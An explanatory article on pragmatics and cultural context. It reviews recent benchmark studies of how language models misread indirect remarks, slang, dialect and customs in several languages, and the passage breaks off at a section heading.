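# How language models misread culture, slang and implied meaning, and whether human feedback corrects it

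## What does a listener need besides the words, and how is a chatbot trained?

Pragmatics is the study of how context shapes what an utterance means beyond its literal content. A Hindi-speaking mother who finds her son in bed at 11 in the morning may ask him, "Beta, kya aaj chutti hai kya?" ("Son, is it a holiday today?"). She is telling him to get up. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses her question to illustrate a test for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A pragmatic misreading occurs when a listener recognises the words but takes them to mean something the speaker did not mean, as a chatbot would if it answered the mother with the date of the next public holiday.

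Language models make mistakes like this with hints, slang, dialect and local custom, and some of the resulting replies insult or patronise people. Developers train the models partly on human ratings of their replies, and many people hope that raters from varied backgrounds will make these mistakes rarer. How far that can work depends on why a model goes wrong. It may lack a fact about the language or the custom, fail to apply that fact to the person speaking, or interpret the message correctly but reply in a way that person finds rude.

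### What people say and what they mean

The literal meaning of a sentence is what its words convey by the conventions of the language, but even that takes some context to settle. *Logic and Conversation*, by the philosopher Grice (1975), gives the example "He is in the grip of a vice". Someone who knows English but not the occasion can tell that some male creature either has a bad habit he cannot shake off or has caught part of his body in a workshop tool. The listener has to know the occasion to tell which meaning is intended, who "he" is, and what time the sentence refers to.

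"I", "here" and "today" each have one fixed meaning, but the person, place or day they refer to depends on who says them, where and when. Philosophers call these words indexicals, and linguists call the phenomenon deixis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* contrasts them with ambiguous words such as "bank", which has a short list of conventional senses, whereas "you" can refer to anyone a speaker might address. The Hindi word "kal" is harder still because it can mean yesterday or tomorrow, and the listener has to work out which from the rest of the conversation. In the mother's question, "today" refers to the day she is speaking. If that is an ordinary Tuesday and she knows it, she can hardly be asking for information.

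To explain how a listener gets from there to "get up", Grice started from the observation that talk is normally cooperative. People in a conversation share at least a loose purpose, and each expects the others to contribute what it requires at that point. Grice called this the cooperative principle and sorted the more specific expectations under it into four groups of maxims. The examples below are his.

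| Maxim | What listeners expect | A remark that depends on it | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | As much information as the exchange needs | A reference for a philosophy job praises only the candidate's English and attendance | The candidate is no good at philosophy |
| Quality | Nothing the speaker believes false or has no evidence for | "X is a fine friend", about a man who has just betrayed a secret | X is a bad friend |
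| Relation | Relevance | "There is a garage round the corner", to a driver who has run out of petrol | The garage is probably open and sells petrol |
| Manner | Clarity, brevity and order | A reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" resembling the song | The singing was dreadful |

Grice called what a speaker conveys this way, without saying it, an implicature. The listener has to infer it. The driver does so by assuming that the remark about the garage is meant to help. The reader of the reference letter has to do a little more, because the writer has openly broken a maxim. The writer taught the candidate, so he must know more than he wrote, and he chose to write, so he is not refusing to cooperate. Most likely, he would rather not put his opinion on paper. The son can reason the same way. His mother knows the date as well as he does, so she would have no reason to ask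 for it. Her question makes sense if she thinks that only a holiday would excuse his being in bed, and she can expect him to see that.

Grice also listed what a listener uses to work this out: the conventional meanings of the words and whatever they refer to, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the setting and earlier conversation, and other background knowledge. He added that both people must have all of this available and must know, or assume, that the other does too. A transcript of the mother's question supplies little besides the words. If it leaves out the hour and the fact that the son is in bed, even a careful reader may take the question literally.

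Two features of Grice's account complicate testing a machine. First, an implicature can be vague. When someone says of a friend who works in a bank that "he hasn't been to prison yet", the speaker may mean that the friend is easily tempted or that his colleagues are treacherous, so a test that accepts only one answer may mark a sensible one wrong. Second, Grice designed his maxims around the efficient exchange of information. He acknowledged that people follow other maxims, such as "Be polite", which can produce their own implicatures, but he left them out of his scheme. Much cultural misreading involves these other maxims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature, later theorists have revised Grice's maxims or, in relevance theory, replaced them with a single principle of communicative efficiency.

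An utterance is also an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* separates the content of a remark from its force, which is what the speaker is doing with it. "You'll be more punctual in the future" has one content, but it may be a prediction, an order or a threat. In an indirect speech act, the speaker performs one act by way of another. "Can you pass the salt?" is a question about ability and usually also a request, and the mother's question is also an order. But in another of the entry's examples, someone who asks whether a friend intends to quit smoking may hope that he will without suggesting that he should. A listener, or a model, can therefore misread people by inferring too much as well as too little.

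### Common ground

The last item on Grice's list, the knowledge that both people have and know they share, is called common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) explains it with an example about email. If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town tomorrow, both men know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she sends one email addressed to both, her visit becomes common ground, and either man can ask the other "Shall we meet her at the station?" without explaining who "her" is.

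An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes between personal and communal common ground. People gain personal common ground through shared experiences, including the current conversation, and communal common ground by belonging to the same group. Two paediatricians who have just met can assume that they share the practices and vocabulary of paediatrics once each knows the other's job. Strangers use accents, clothes and introductions to work out which groups they have in common, and they ask when these clues are not enough.

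The same entry argues that chatbots are short of both kinds. They have no childhood, home town or profession, and the only community an English-speaking chatbot shares with its users is that of English speakers, so a nuclear physicist will wonder whether it can follow talk of leptons and quarks. Current models do have the knowledge to discuss particle physics at length. But a model that has learned the vocabulary of many communities may still not know which of them a user belongs to, unless the user says so or the wording gives it away.

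### What "culture" covers

Members of a community share etiquette. In Malayalam, a polite speaker addresses a friend's older sister as "Anjana chechi", her name plus a word for elder sister. According to Singh and colleagues, "Anjana" alone is disrespectful and "chechi" alone is too impersonal. Communities also share references. A Punjabi parent who says "once my daughter is married, I will bathe in the Ganga" is expressing relief at completing a great parental duty, and may have no plans to visit the river. Communities share vocabulary too, such as "myocardial infarction" among doctors and "Noe Valley" among San Franciscans. Here, "culture" means etiquette, shared references and group vocabulary.

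Anthropologists call the skill of using language appropriately in a social setting "communicative competence" and distinguish it from knowledge of grammar. In *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024) looked for this skill in a much-discussed 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. When Roose asked for the chatbot's internal code name, it apologized and gave a reason for declining, as polite speakers of American English do to soften a refusal. One transcript cannot show how reliable the skill was, but it does show that a model can pick up some customs from text without belonging to a social group, at least where the custom is as well documented as American politeness.

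Researchers in language technology have not settled on a definition of culture. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) argues that people enact culture as they talk, so a list of facts about a group captures little of it, and a system that learns from what people write about customs will mostly learn stereotypes. Most studies use a substitute that is easier to count. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of the field, finds language, region, nationality and demographic group all used this way, although these are different things. Some substitute is hard to avoid, and *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends treating each one as a partial view of culture.

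Nationality can be only a partial guide to culture, as India shows. For *Common to Whom?* (2026), Madhusudan, More and colleagues asked five people from each of five Indian regions 611 questions about everyday life. They recorded an answer for a region only when at least four of its five participants agreed. Every region had an answer to 132 questions, and all five answers matched on 52 of those (39.4%). Regions differed, for instance, on the usual gift for new parents, which was bangles in the South, clothes in the East and West, and jewellery in the North.

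Five people are a small panel for a region of many millions, and the researchers matched answers strictly, so "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as a disagreement about festive fabrics. A looser rule would raise the agreement figure, but the harvest games would still differ, with the bull-taming sport of jallikattu in the South and kite flying in Central India. The team also gave eight language models multiple-choice questions that did not name a region. The models chose Central and North Indian answers 30 to 40% more often than they would have if they had favored no region, so a user from Kolkata who asks about an "Indian" custom may well be told about one from another region.

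Language is also an unreliable substitute for culture. A pensioner in Glasgow and a student in Lagos may both write to a chatbot in English, and each belongs to many communities, by age, work, faith and neighbourhood.

### Slang, idiom, dialect and in-group speech

A listener needs different help with different kinds of unfamiliar wording, though people often call all of it "slang". Slang proper is informal vocabulary that speakers use in place of ordinary words and tend to replace quickly, such as "mid" for mediocre. An up-to-date glossary would solve most of the listener's problem with it. An idiom is a fixed phrase whose meaning does not follow from its parts. "Kick the bucket" is old, and nearly every fluent speaker knows it, but nobody could work out its meaning from the individual words.

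A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar, pronunciation and words. Jones and colleagues use the term only for regional varieties, and call those of social classes sociolects and those of ethnic groups ethnolects. In ordinary use, "dialect" covers all of them, including African American Vernacular English (AAVE), also called African American Language. In AAVE, "she be late" means that she is usually late. A reader who mistakes it for an ungrammatical "she is late" misunderstands the sentence, and insults the speaker by correcting it.

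In-group speech depends on who is talking to whom. Professional jargon is a mild example. A stronger one is the reclaimed slur, an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. The same word from an outsider may be an attack, and a glossary is not enough to tell the two uses apart, because the difference depends on who is speaking and who is listening. In-group speech overlaps with slang, since much American slang began as African American vocabulary and lost its connection with the group as it spread.

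### Three ways to get a remark wrong

A chatbot can answer a remark of this sort badly for three reasons. In a knowledge gap, the model lacks a fact, word sense or custom needed to interpret the remark. In an inference error, it has that knowledge but does not apply it to this speaker and situation. In a norm error, it interprets the remark correctly but replies in a way that the speaker's community finds unsuitable or offensive.

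One of Singh and colleagues' Tamil examples can show all three. A mother tells guests who are leaving, "kai nenachu po", literally "wet your hands and go", which is a warm invitation to stay and eat. Suppose one of the guests, a newcomer to Tamil customs, types the phrase into a chatbot and asks how to reply.

- **Knowledge gap.** The chatbot suggests thanking her for the reminder about hygiene and asking where the tap is. It would give the same explanation if someone asked what the phrase meant.
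- **Inference error.** Asked for the meaning of the phrase, the chatbot explains correctly that it is an invitation to a meal. Told about the guests at the door, it fixes on the word "go" and drafts an apology for having stayed too long.
- **Norm error.** The chatbot recognises the invitation and drafts "No thank you, we're not hungry." South Asian speakers tend to avoid refusing so directly, and the hostess may take it as a snub.

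A bad reply does not always reveal its cause. The answer about the tap could also come from a model that has learned what the phrase means but failed to connect it with the scene. Asking the model separately what the phrase means can help tell these cases apart, but the check is imperfect because a model may produce a fact under one wording of a question and miss it under another.

Other researchers use different categories. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) borrows a scheme that distinguishes grasping a speaker's goal, recognising devices such as irony, and being aware of social norms and roles. The first and last resemble the categories of inference and norms used here. The scheme has no separate category for missing knowledge, which matters a good deal when the phrase is Tamil and most of the training text is English.

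### How developers train a chatbot

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts itself to predict the next fragment, a word or part of one, from the fragments before it. Developers trained OLMo-2, a family of models that Yu and colleagues tested, on up to six trillion fragments. Most of a model's information about Tamil hospitality or the meaning of "mid" comes from this stage, and so from whatever people happened to write down. That text leaves out much of the setting in which people speak, such as the time of day, the tone of voice, or the fact that the guests already have their shoes on.

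After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a request. Given a question, it may continue with three more questions, as a page from an exam would. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example requests paired with good answers so that it learns to respond as an assistant. The model also learns the tone of these examples. If nearly all of them are brisk and direct, they give it little evidence that a brisk refusal is rude in some places.

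The third stage is preference tuning, in which developers train the model to produce the kinds of replies people prefer. A rater, someone paid or invited to judge replies, typically sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies by predicting what raters would prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a newer method, trains the chatbot directly on the rated pairs, without a separate reward model.

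Raters judge each reply as a whole. When a rater prefers the reply that graciously accepts the meal to the one that asks about the tap, the choice helps, but it does not show whether the model wrote the rejected reply because it did not know the phrase or because it failed to apply it. A rater who has never heard the phrase may also choose the reply that asks about the tap.

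## Why do language models take indirect remarks literally?

The strongest models tested in 2026 interpret most indirect remarks in English correctly, and they outscore native speakers on some written tests. Smaller models misread far more of these remarks, usually by taking them literally. Results for other languages are sparser and come mostly from open models. In Hindi and Punjabi, such models mistook a polite refusal for a promise and a proverbial vow for a travel plan.

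### Implied meaning in English

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight models 943 multiple-choice questions in English and 943 in Mandarin Chinese. Some questions describe short scenes that researchers wrote for the purpose, and others use dialogue from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* (English) and *My Own Swordsman* (Chinese). A question about irony, for example, asks what the speaker meant, and one of the wrong answers is the literal meaning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models and for native speakers. "Broken maxims" are remarks, like the evasive job reference, that convey something by openly breaking one of Grice's maxims.

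| | Written scenes, English | Comedy irony, English | Comedy irony, Chinese | Comedy broken maxims, English | Comedy broken maxims, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 97 | 95 | 95 | 87 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88 | 85 | 78 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 | 48 | 35 | 47 | 23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57 | 35 | 42 | 45 | 28 |
| Native speakers | not tested | 85 | 90 | 79 | 91 |

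Gemini-3.5-Flash, a Google model, outscored the native speakers in three of the four comparisons. The margins are thin, and each comedy column rests on about 20 questions and ten people, all from the University of Cambridge. The model's training data may also have included the scripts, although the researchers changed the characters' names to make the scripts harder to recognise. Still, the model scored 95% on irony in two languages, so it is clearly not confined to literal meanings. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, got fewer than half of the English comedy questions right.

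Literal readings were the most common mistake, making up 79% of the eight models' errors on the written English scenes. People make the same mistake, but it accounts for a smaller share of their errors. For irony in the Chinese comedy, 76% of the models' errors were literal readings, compared with 15% of the native speakers' errors. The figures for English irony were much closer, at 54% and 45%. Weak models produce most of the pooled errors, so these figures describe them better than they describe Gemini.

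Models do worse at recognizing implied meaning in recorded conversation than in existing tests. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, asked models whether something a speaker had implied was true or false. GPT-5.4 with reasoning mode on got 81% right on 144 short exchanges from existing tests, and people got 91%. On 50 exchanges from recorded telephone calls, the best model, Llama-3.3-70B, got 60% and people got 78%. The other models in the comparison did worse than chance.

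In one of the calls, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which is supposed to imply that the household plays golf there. Many readers would hesitate over that too. The researchers also scored people and models by different standards. Each person rated how likely the implied statements were, and a rating above that person's own average counted as correct. In half the items the speaker then took the implication back, which lowered the average and made it easier to exceed. The true gap between people and models is therefore probably smaller than 18 points.

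The same study tested whether models notice when a speaker withdraws an implication. For example, someone who has hinted that Cai needs help buying drinks may add that Cai must have found somebody by now. To pass, a model had to recognise the original hint and then become less confident of it. The best model did both on 40% of the telephone exchanges, compared with 72% for people. GPT-5.4 kept its judgement 96% of the time when the next remark was irrelevant, but revised it correctly only 32% of the time when the speaker took a hint back. A chatbot with this weakness could keep acting on a hint that the user has withdrawn.

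Large models do better when the listener needs only common knowledge and a sense of degree. In the party game Wavelength, one player gives a clue, such as "early winter", and the other guesses where it falls on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100). *On the Same Wavelength* (2025) reports that the largest models' guesses were about as close to the target as guesses by people in the United States. The people's guesses varied more, so a model may match the average listener while missing how much listeners differ.

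A model could do well on many of these tests by avoiding the literal answer. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) prevents this by keeping the utterance fixed and changing the scene. "Have you done your homework?" is an order to stop playing when a stern father says it to a daughter who is gaming. When a panicked student says it to her classmates, it is closer to a confession that she has not finished hers. GPT-4o wrote several scenes for each of 300 questions, and the researchers kept 819 cases in which at least four of five people agreed on the meaning. The model chooses among five readings, and each wrong reading would suit the same question in another scene.

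On the 400 hardest cases, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%, while the average person scored 88%. Arai and Ren chose some of these cases because people and models had disagreed about them, which widens the gap between the two. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%.

Many of the errors came from reading too much into a remark, the reverse of taking it literally. In one scene, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because of the word "confidently". In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, for the volume to be turned down. A model interpreted this as an apology for not considering the child's love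 of music, although people took it as a request. In such cases, models gave too much weight to a single detail, and they were more likely than people to infer bad intentions.

### Implied meaning in other languages

Some models understand indirect remarks better in one language than in another. In Cao and colleagues' test, Gemini averaged 93% in both English and Chinese, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 67% in English and 54% in Chinese. The four models from Chinese developers averaged 67% in English and 71% in Chinese, and the four from American developers averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese. The researchers suggest that the mix of languages in the training text may explain the pattern, since only about 8% of the Llama 3 models' text was multilingual. Because each group had only four models, they treat this as an association rather than proof.

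Some failures may come from poor comprehension of the language itself. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three popular models on ordinary comprehension in 12 languages and found that they did worse than people in every one. The models did better in several Romance languages than in English. A low score on hints in Punjabi could therefore partly reflect poor comprehension of Punjabi in general.

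The most detailed evidence on Indian languages comes from Singh and colleagues' *VakyArth*, the test that includes the mother's question about the holiday. It has 578 items: 185 in Hindi, 125 in Punjabi, and 134 each in Tamil and Malayalam. A native speaker of each language wrote its items from scratch, and the team checked them for ambiguity and removed those that could be answered from surface clues. The items cover words whose reference shifts (such as "kal"), indirect requests and refusals, implicature, social conventions, and how sentences fit together in a passage.

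The test covered five models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3-32B, Sarvam-105B (which its developers trained specially on Indian languages) and Command-A. They range from 8 billion to 111 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. The test included none of the leading commercial models, so the results are weak evidence of how Gemini, GPT or Claude would do. The items were written in Latin letters, as South Asians often type their languages, and many mixed in English words. When the team repeated the multiple-choice questions in the languages' own scripts, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.5%, so unfamiliar spelling accounts for some of the errors.

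In one Hindi item, a woman answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi", literally "let's see, I'll try". The models predicted that she meant to come, but a Hindi speaker recognises a polite refusal. The listener can infer this roughly as Grice described. A person who wanted to come could easily say yes, and a flat no would embarrass the host, so a noncommittal reply is the considerate way to decline. None of the words is rare, and English speakers use "I'll try" in the same way. A chatbot helping the host count guests would wrongly include her.

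In one item, a Punjabi parent promises to bathe in the Ganga after a daughter's wedding. People speak of this bath to mark the end of a great duty, but all five models predicted a trip to the river. General reasoning about cooperative speakers may suggest that a remark about bathing is odd in a conversation about weddings, but the listener still has to know the expression to understand it. Sarvam's special training did not help it with this item.

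In another Punjabi item, an aunt tells a younger relative "tu taan bada kamzor lag reha hai", or "you look quite thin", which elders conventionally say to show concern. The models had to decide whether the statement "The aunt was mocking the speaker's health" followed from the remark, contradicted it, or did neither. The official answer was "contradiction". Singh and colleagues write that all five models misread the remark as mockery, but the individual answers they print show that only Llama did, by answering that the statement followed. The other four answered "neutral", which misses the affection in the remark but does not treat it as mockery. A careful reader who knew nothing of Punjabi families might well give the same answer.

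On multiple-choice questions with a clearly literal wrong answer, the models chose that answer in 59.1% of their errors, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three wrong answers. The errors are therefore not random, and they fit the pattern in Chinese and English.

Four models also tended to fail the same items. In the three-label format used for the aunt's remark, all four got the same 24.7% of items wrong, and the same 41.7% of those about social conventions. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that current models misread some conventions regardless of their general ability. It could also mean that a few of the official answers are debatable, like the one for the aunt's remark.

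### How the test format changes the score

The question format greatly affects these results. On implicature in Hindi, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.91 when choosing among four interpretations and 0.30 when applying one of the three labels. Not all the other models showed the same drop.

| Hindi implicature | Four answer choices | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.91 | 0.30 |
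| Qwen3-32B | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Sarvam-105B | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Command-A | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Singh and colleagues attribute the gap between the formats to the answer choices, which help the model. The correct interpretation is already listed, so the model only has to recognise it, and an option such as "she is politely declining" may suggest a reading that the model would not have produced alone. Real conversations don't come with such a list, so multiple-choice scores overstate how well a chatbot will handle an indirect remark.

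The labels can also make a model seem to understand less than it does. In one Punjabi item, an angry father says he has told Raj a hundred times not to play ball in the house, and the model must judge the statement that he has said so 99 times before. The correct label is "contradiction", because the father is exaggerating. Singh and colleagues made "contradiction" the answer to 57.5% of these items, knowing that models tend to accept the literal reading. On those items, the models chose "contradiction" only 23.1% of the time and answered that the statement followed 53.8% of the time. A model that tends to agree will score badly on such a test even if it could explain the father's exaggeration when asked. Qwen and Command-A did well on the Hindi items in this format, so models don't always need answer choices to do well.

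Most scores for a single topic in a single language are also based on only about six to fourteen questions. A score of 0.91 is ten correct answers out of eleven, and 0.30 is three out of ten. The two formats also used different sets of questions. The overall pattern is more reliable, because every model did better with choices than with labels in all four languages. Gemma averaged 0.86 with choices and 0.43 with labels over the whole test.

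Another limit is that each language has only one author. Madhusudan and colleagues found that Indians from different regions often disagree about customs, so a single Hindi speaker cannot represent them all. Singh and colleagues also give no human scores on the same test, so readers cannot tell how far the models fall below a typical Punjabi speaker.

Translation, the third format, uses neither choices nor labels, but it is hard to score automatically. Qwen3-32B translated a Malayalam speaker's "Don't come here" as "Come here". A human rater gave the translation one out of five, but a program that compares translations with a reference version gave it 0.78, a fairly high score, because most of the other words matched.

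A model may answer correctly without interpreting the remark. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the conversations from their test and asked models about the implied statements alone. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still answered every item correctly for statements that people infer from the word "some", such as that "not all places" do a certain thing. Such statements are usually true in the real world, so a model can get them right without knowing what anyone said.

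### Rare customs and missing scenes

One explanation for literal reading is that some conventions seldom appear in the training text. This fits the failure on the Ganga vow and the better results of Chinese-developed models on Chinese. People also rarely write down what everyone around them knows, so a phrase may occur often without an explanation nearby. More text in a language may therefore be of limited use. Despite its special training, Sarvam scored 0.77 on Singh and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, against 0.86 for the much smaller Gemma. The two models differ in many other ways, so the extra text may have helped Sarvam, but not enough to make up for whatever advantages Gemma had.

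Another explanation is that training text leaves out much of the situation in which people speak. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, argue that a model can learn grammar from patterns among nearby words, but that text gives it less direct information about what people believe and intend. If so, models that are good at reasoning about minds should also be good at understanding implied meaning.

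They checked this with 48 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, using 16 sets of questions about implied meaning and 22 about people's beliefs, wishes and intentions. Models that scored higher on one kind of question tended to score higher on the other (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match). After the researchers allowed for model size and fine-tuning, a model's score on reasoning about minds predicted its score on implied meaning better than its general language ability did. The two skills probably share something, but the result does not show that a lack of recorded scenes causes the failures.

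Pictures allow a more direct check because they can restore part of the scene. In *Read the Room, Read the Image*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) paired 102 indirect requests in Korean and English with images that show where the speakers are and how they relate to each other. For instance, "It's cold in here" may be a request to close the window if the listener can do so. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The open models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

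Models still struggled, and accuracy fell as the requests became less conventional and depended more on the scene. Most did worse in Korean than in English, but HyperCLOVA and KoLLaVA, which have Korean-specific training, did as well or slightly better in Korean. So an image did not make up for unfamiliarity with how Koreans hint. However, a wrong answer can also come from misreading the picture, and the 102 items cover two languages and three levels of indirectness, with only about 17 for each combination.

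### Knowledge a model has but does not use

A third explanation is that the model has the knowledge it needs but fails to apply it. Researchers can test this by changing how the model approaches the question, without altering the model itself or giving it new facts about the remark. If the answer improves, the model already had the facts it needed.

In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) gave models a summary of a theory and told them to reason by it when answering 520 English questions about irony, metaphor, indirect requests, deceit and broken conversational maxims. One summary described Grice's cooperative principle and maxims. The other described relevance theory, which holds that a listener looks for an interpretation that is worth the effort of working it out. Without a theory, GPT-4o scored 84% when it answered directly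 and 88% when it reasoned step by step. With either theory, it scored about 94%. The largest gain over the better of the two prompts without a theory was 9.6 percentage points, for phi-4, a smaller model, with Grice's theory.

The theories made some results worse, chiefly in the smallest models:

| Model and task | Answer only | Grice's theory | Relevance theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, deceit | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
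| Llama-3.1-8B, broken maxims | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, deceit | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, broken maxims | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

In a typical deceit question, a boy switches off the television, picks up a textbook and tells his mother that he has been reading. A small model prompted with the principle that speakers cooperate and tell the truth may give an innocent explanation for his answer. Sato and colleagues do not establish why the scores fell, but they suggest trying theories of politeness, which deal more directly with social motives. Grice's maxims leave out politeness, so they may be least useful for interpreting remarks motivated by it.

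It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the theories themselves. Telling GPT-4o to think in line with graph theory, a branch of mathematics, left its score at 84%. Only naming Grice's theory raised the score to 90.2%, but only naming an invented "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory" raised it to 90.0%. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from the hint that the question concerns pragmatics. The full summary of Grice's theory added almost four more points.

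Arai and Ren got a similar result with plainer instructions. They told models to consider the question, then the scene, then the speaker's intention, and to avoid assuming hostility or inferring more than the scene supports. The score of GPT-5-nano, a small model, rose from 41% to 73% on their full set of cases, so it evidently could already answer many of the questions it had been getting wrong. Larger models' scores barely changed, and the instructions did not correct their remaining errors, such as interpreting an offer to carry the shopping as contempt.

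More reasoning does not always help, and it can make models read words more literally. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much reasoning models wrote out before answering. A person who hears "Some boys play" normally concludes that not all of them do, although in strict logic "some" is compatible with "all". Qwen3-32B drew this conclusion 51 percentage points less often with full reasoning than with none. In 30 of 40 open models, reasoning led to a more literal reading of "some", "or" or both. GPT-5 also became more literal, by 21 points for "some" and 19 for "or", when its reasoning effort was raised from the lowest setting to the highest.

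DeepSeek-V4 moved in the opposite direction. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took "some" less literally when it answered yes or no, but slightly more literally when it had three options.

Kou and colleagues also stopped the reasoning partway and asked for an immediate answer. After 128 fragments of text, Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 37 points more often than it did with no reasoning, but after 1,024 fragments it chose it 22 points less often. The model reached the ordinary interpretation, then dropped it as the reasoning continued. Only the length of the reasoning changed, so the model can't have lacked the knowledge it needed. This is the clearest evidence of an inference error in any of these studies.

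Reasoning had a better effect on remarks that depend on their context, raising Qwen3-8B's score by 17.5 points on one collection of indirect answers and by 10.7 on figurative language. Cao and colleagues found that asking models to think about what the speaker believes and wants reduced the share of their errors that were literal readings, whereas a general instruction to think step by step slightly increased it. However, some literal errors were replaced by other wrong answers, and Gemini's accuracy fell slightly with both instructions.

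Knowledge gaps are harder to demonstrate. Singh and colleagues did not separately ask the models what each phrase meant, so a model that predicted a trip to the Ganga may never have learned about the vow or may have failed to recall it.

In another item, a Punjabi aunt greets a latecomer with "The VIP has arrived, now we can start the program", and all five models took it as a warm welcome. English speakers use the same sarcasm, so an unfamiliar custom is unlikely to be the cause, though weak Punjabi might be. In the Tamil question about the mother who tells departing guests to wet their hands and go, two models answered that she wanted them to wash. The other three chose "Told them to go home and eat". They may have guessed, but the answer suggests that they connected wet hands with a meal and then took "go" literally.

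## Why do slang and new words mislead language models?

Slang can mislead a language model in four ways. A word may be too rare in the training text for the model to have learned it, or it may be newer than the text. It may be an old word with a new sense, such as "tea" for gossip. Or the model may have learned an expression but miss how the speaker means it. For example, gamers say "let him cook" both to cheer a player on and to mock one.

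Rare and new words create knowledge gaps. A model may also know the right sense of "tea" or "let him cook" but fail to choose it, which is an inference error. In recent tests, the best models could define most slang from before their training text ended, but only a minority of newer words. One example sentence for a word helped them a good deal.

### New words in Korean

Korean speakers often form new words by joining syllables from existing ones. "Gapbunssa", a sudden awkward silence, takes one syllable each from the words for "suddenly", "mood" and "turn chilly". Someone who has never seen the word would find it hard to work out its meaning from those syllables.

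*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 new words that lexicographers had collected from Korean online news between 2020 and 2024. When the models had to choose which of five new words fitted a gap in a sentence, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 66%, and the average was 47%. Most wrong answers were similar to the correct word in meaning or form, so the models usually grasped what the sentence was about but could not tell similar new words apart.

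The models did worse at explaining how blends and abbreviations were built, with GPT-5.4 scoring just under 50 out of 100. It traced "danmato" to the words for "sweet" and "tomato", but it mistook a blend of "hell" and "Kosdaq", a Korean stock market, for one of "health" and "doctor". These words are hard for people too. On samples of 50 words, ten linguistics majors did significantly better than GPT-5.4 at filling gaps and explaining blends, but ten other native speakers did not.

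The models also wrote dictionary definitions, averaging 5.93 points out of 10 when they saw only the word and 7.18 when they also saw a sentence that used it. GPT-5.4 rose from 7.49 to 8.69. These scores overstate the models' accuracy because three of the ten points are for style and two are for matching the tone of the reference definition, so a well-written but wrong definition of a neutral word could earn five.

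GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, well after all these words had appeared in the news, so their newness can't fully explain its mistakes. Lee and colleagues suggest that many of the words are simply uncommon.

In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) looked at the effect of newness more directly. They dated 4,271 new Korean words and asked 21 models to define about 2,500 of them. They then compared results for words from before and after each model's cutoff, the date when its training text ends. The table shows the percentage of words that models defined correctly.

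| | Word alone, before cutoff | Word alone, after cutoff | With a sentence, before cutoff | With a sentence, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9 | 25.8 | 71.9 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 57.5 | 19.5 | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8 | 11.2 | 62.2 | 41.8 |
| Average of 13 commercial models | 34.7 | 11.1 | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| Average of 8 open models | 11.1 | 1.1 | 31.4 | 15.3 |

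The newest words have had the least time to spread, so their rarity may explain some of the drop after the cutoff. But models with later cutoffs did better across the board, so the age of the training text also matters. Each of five models that the researchers followed year by year could define only 13 to 30% of the words even from its own cutoff year, probably because people had not yet written much about them.

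The scoring counted partly correct definitions as wrong, and the commercial models ran with little or no reasoning. A chatbot that reasoned for longer might work out more meanings from the sentence.

Colloquial words were the hardest. The commercial models correctly defined only 27% of them, but 37% of institutional terms. About half of the colloquial words are blends and abbreviations, while institutional terms are mostly strings of whole nouns, whose parts reveal much of the meaning. Seeing a word in a sentence therefore helped more with colloquial words, adding about 20 percentage points, compared with 13 for institutional terms.

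### Regional slang in English

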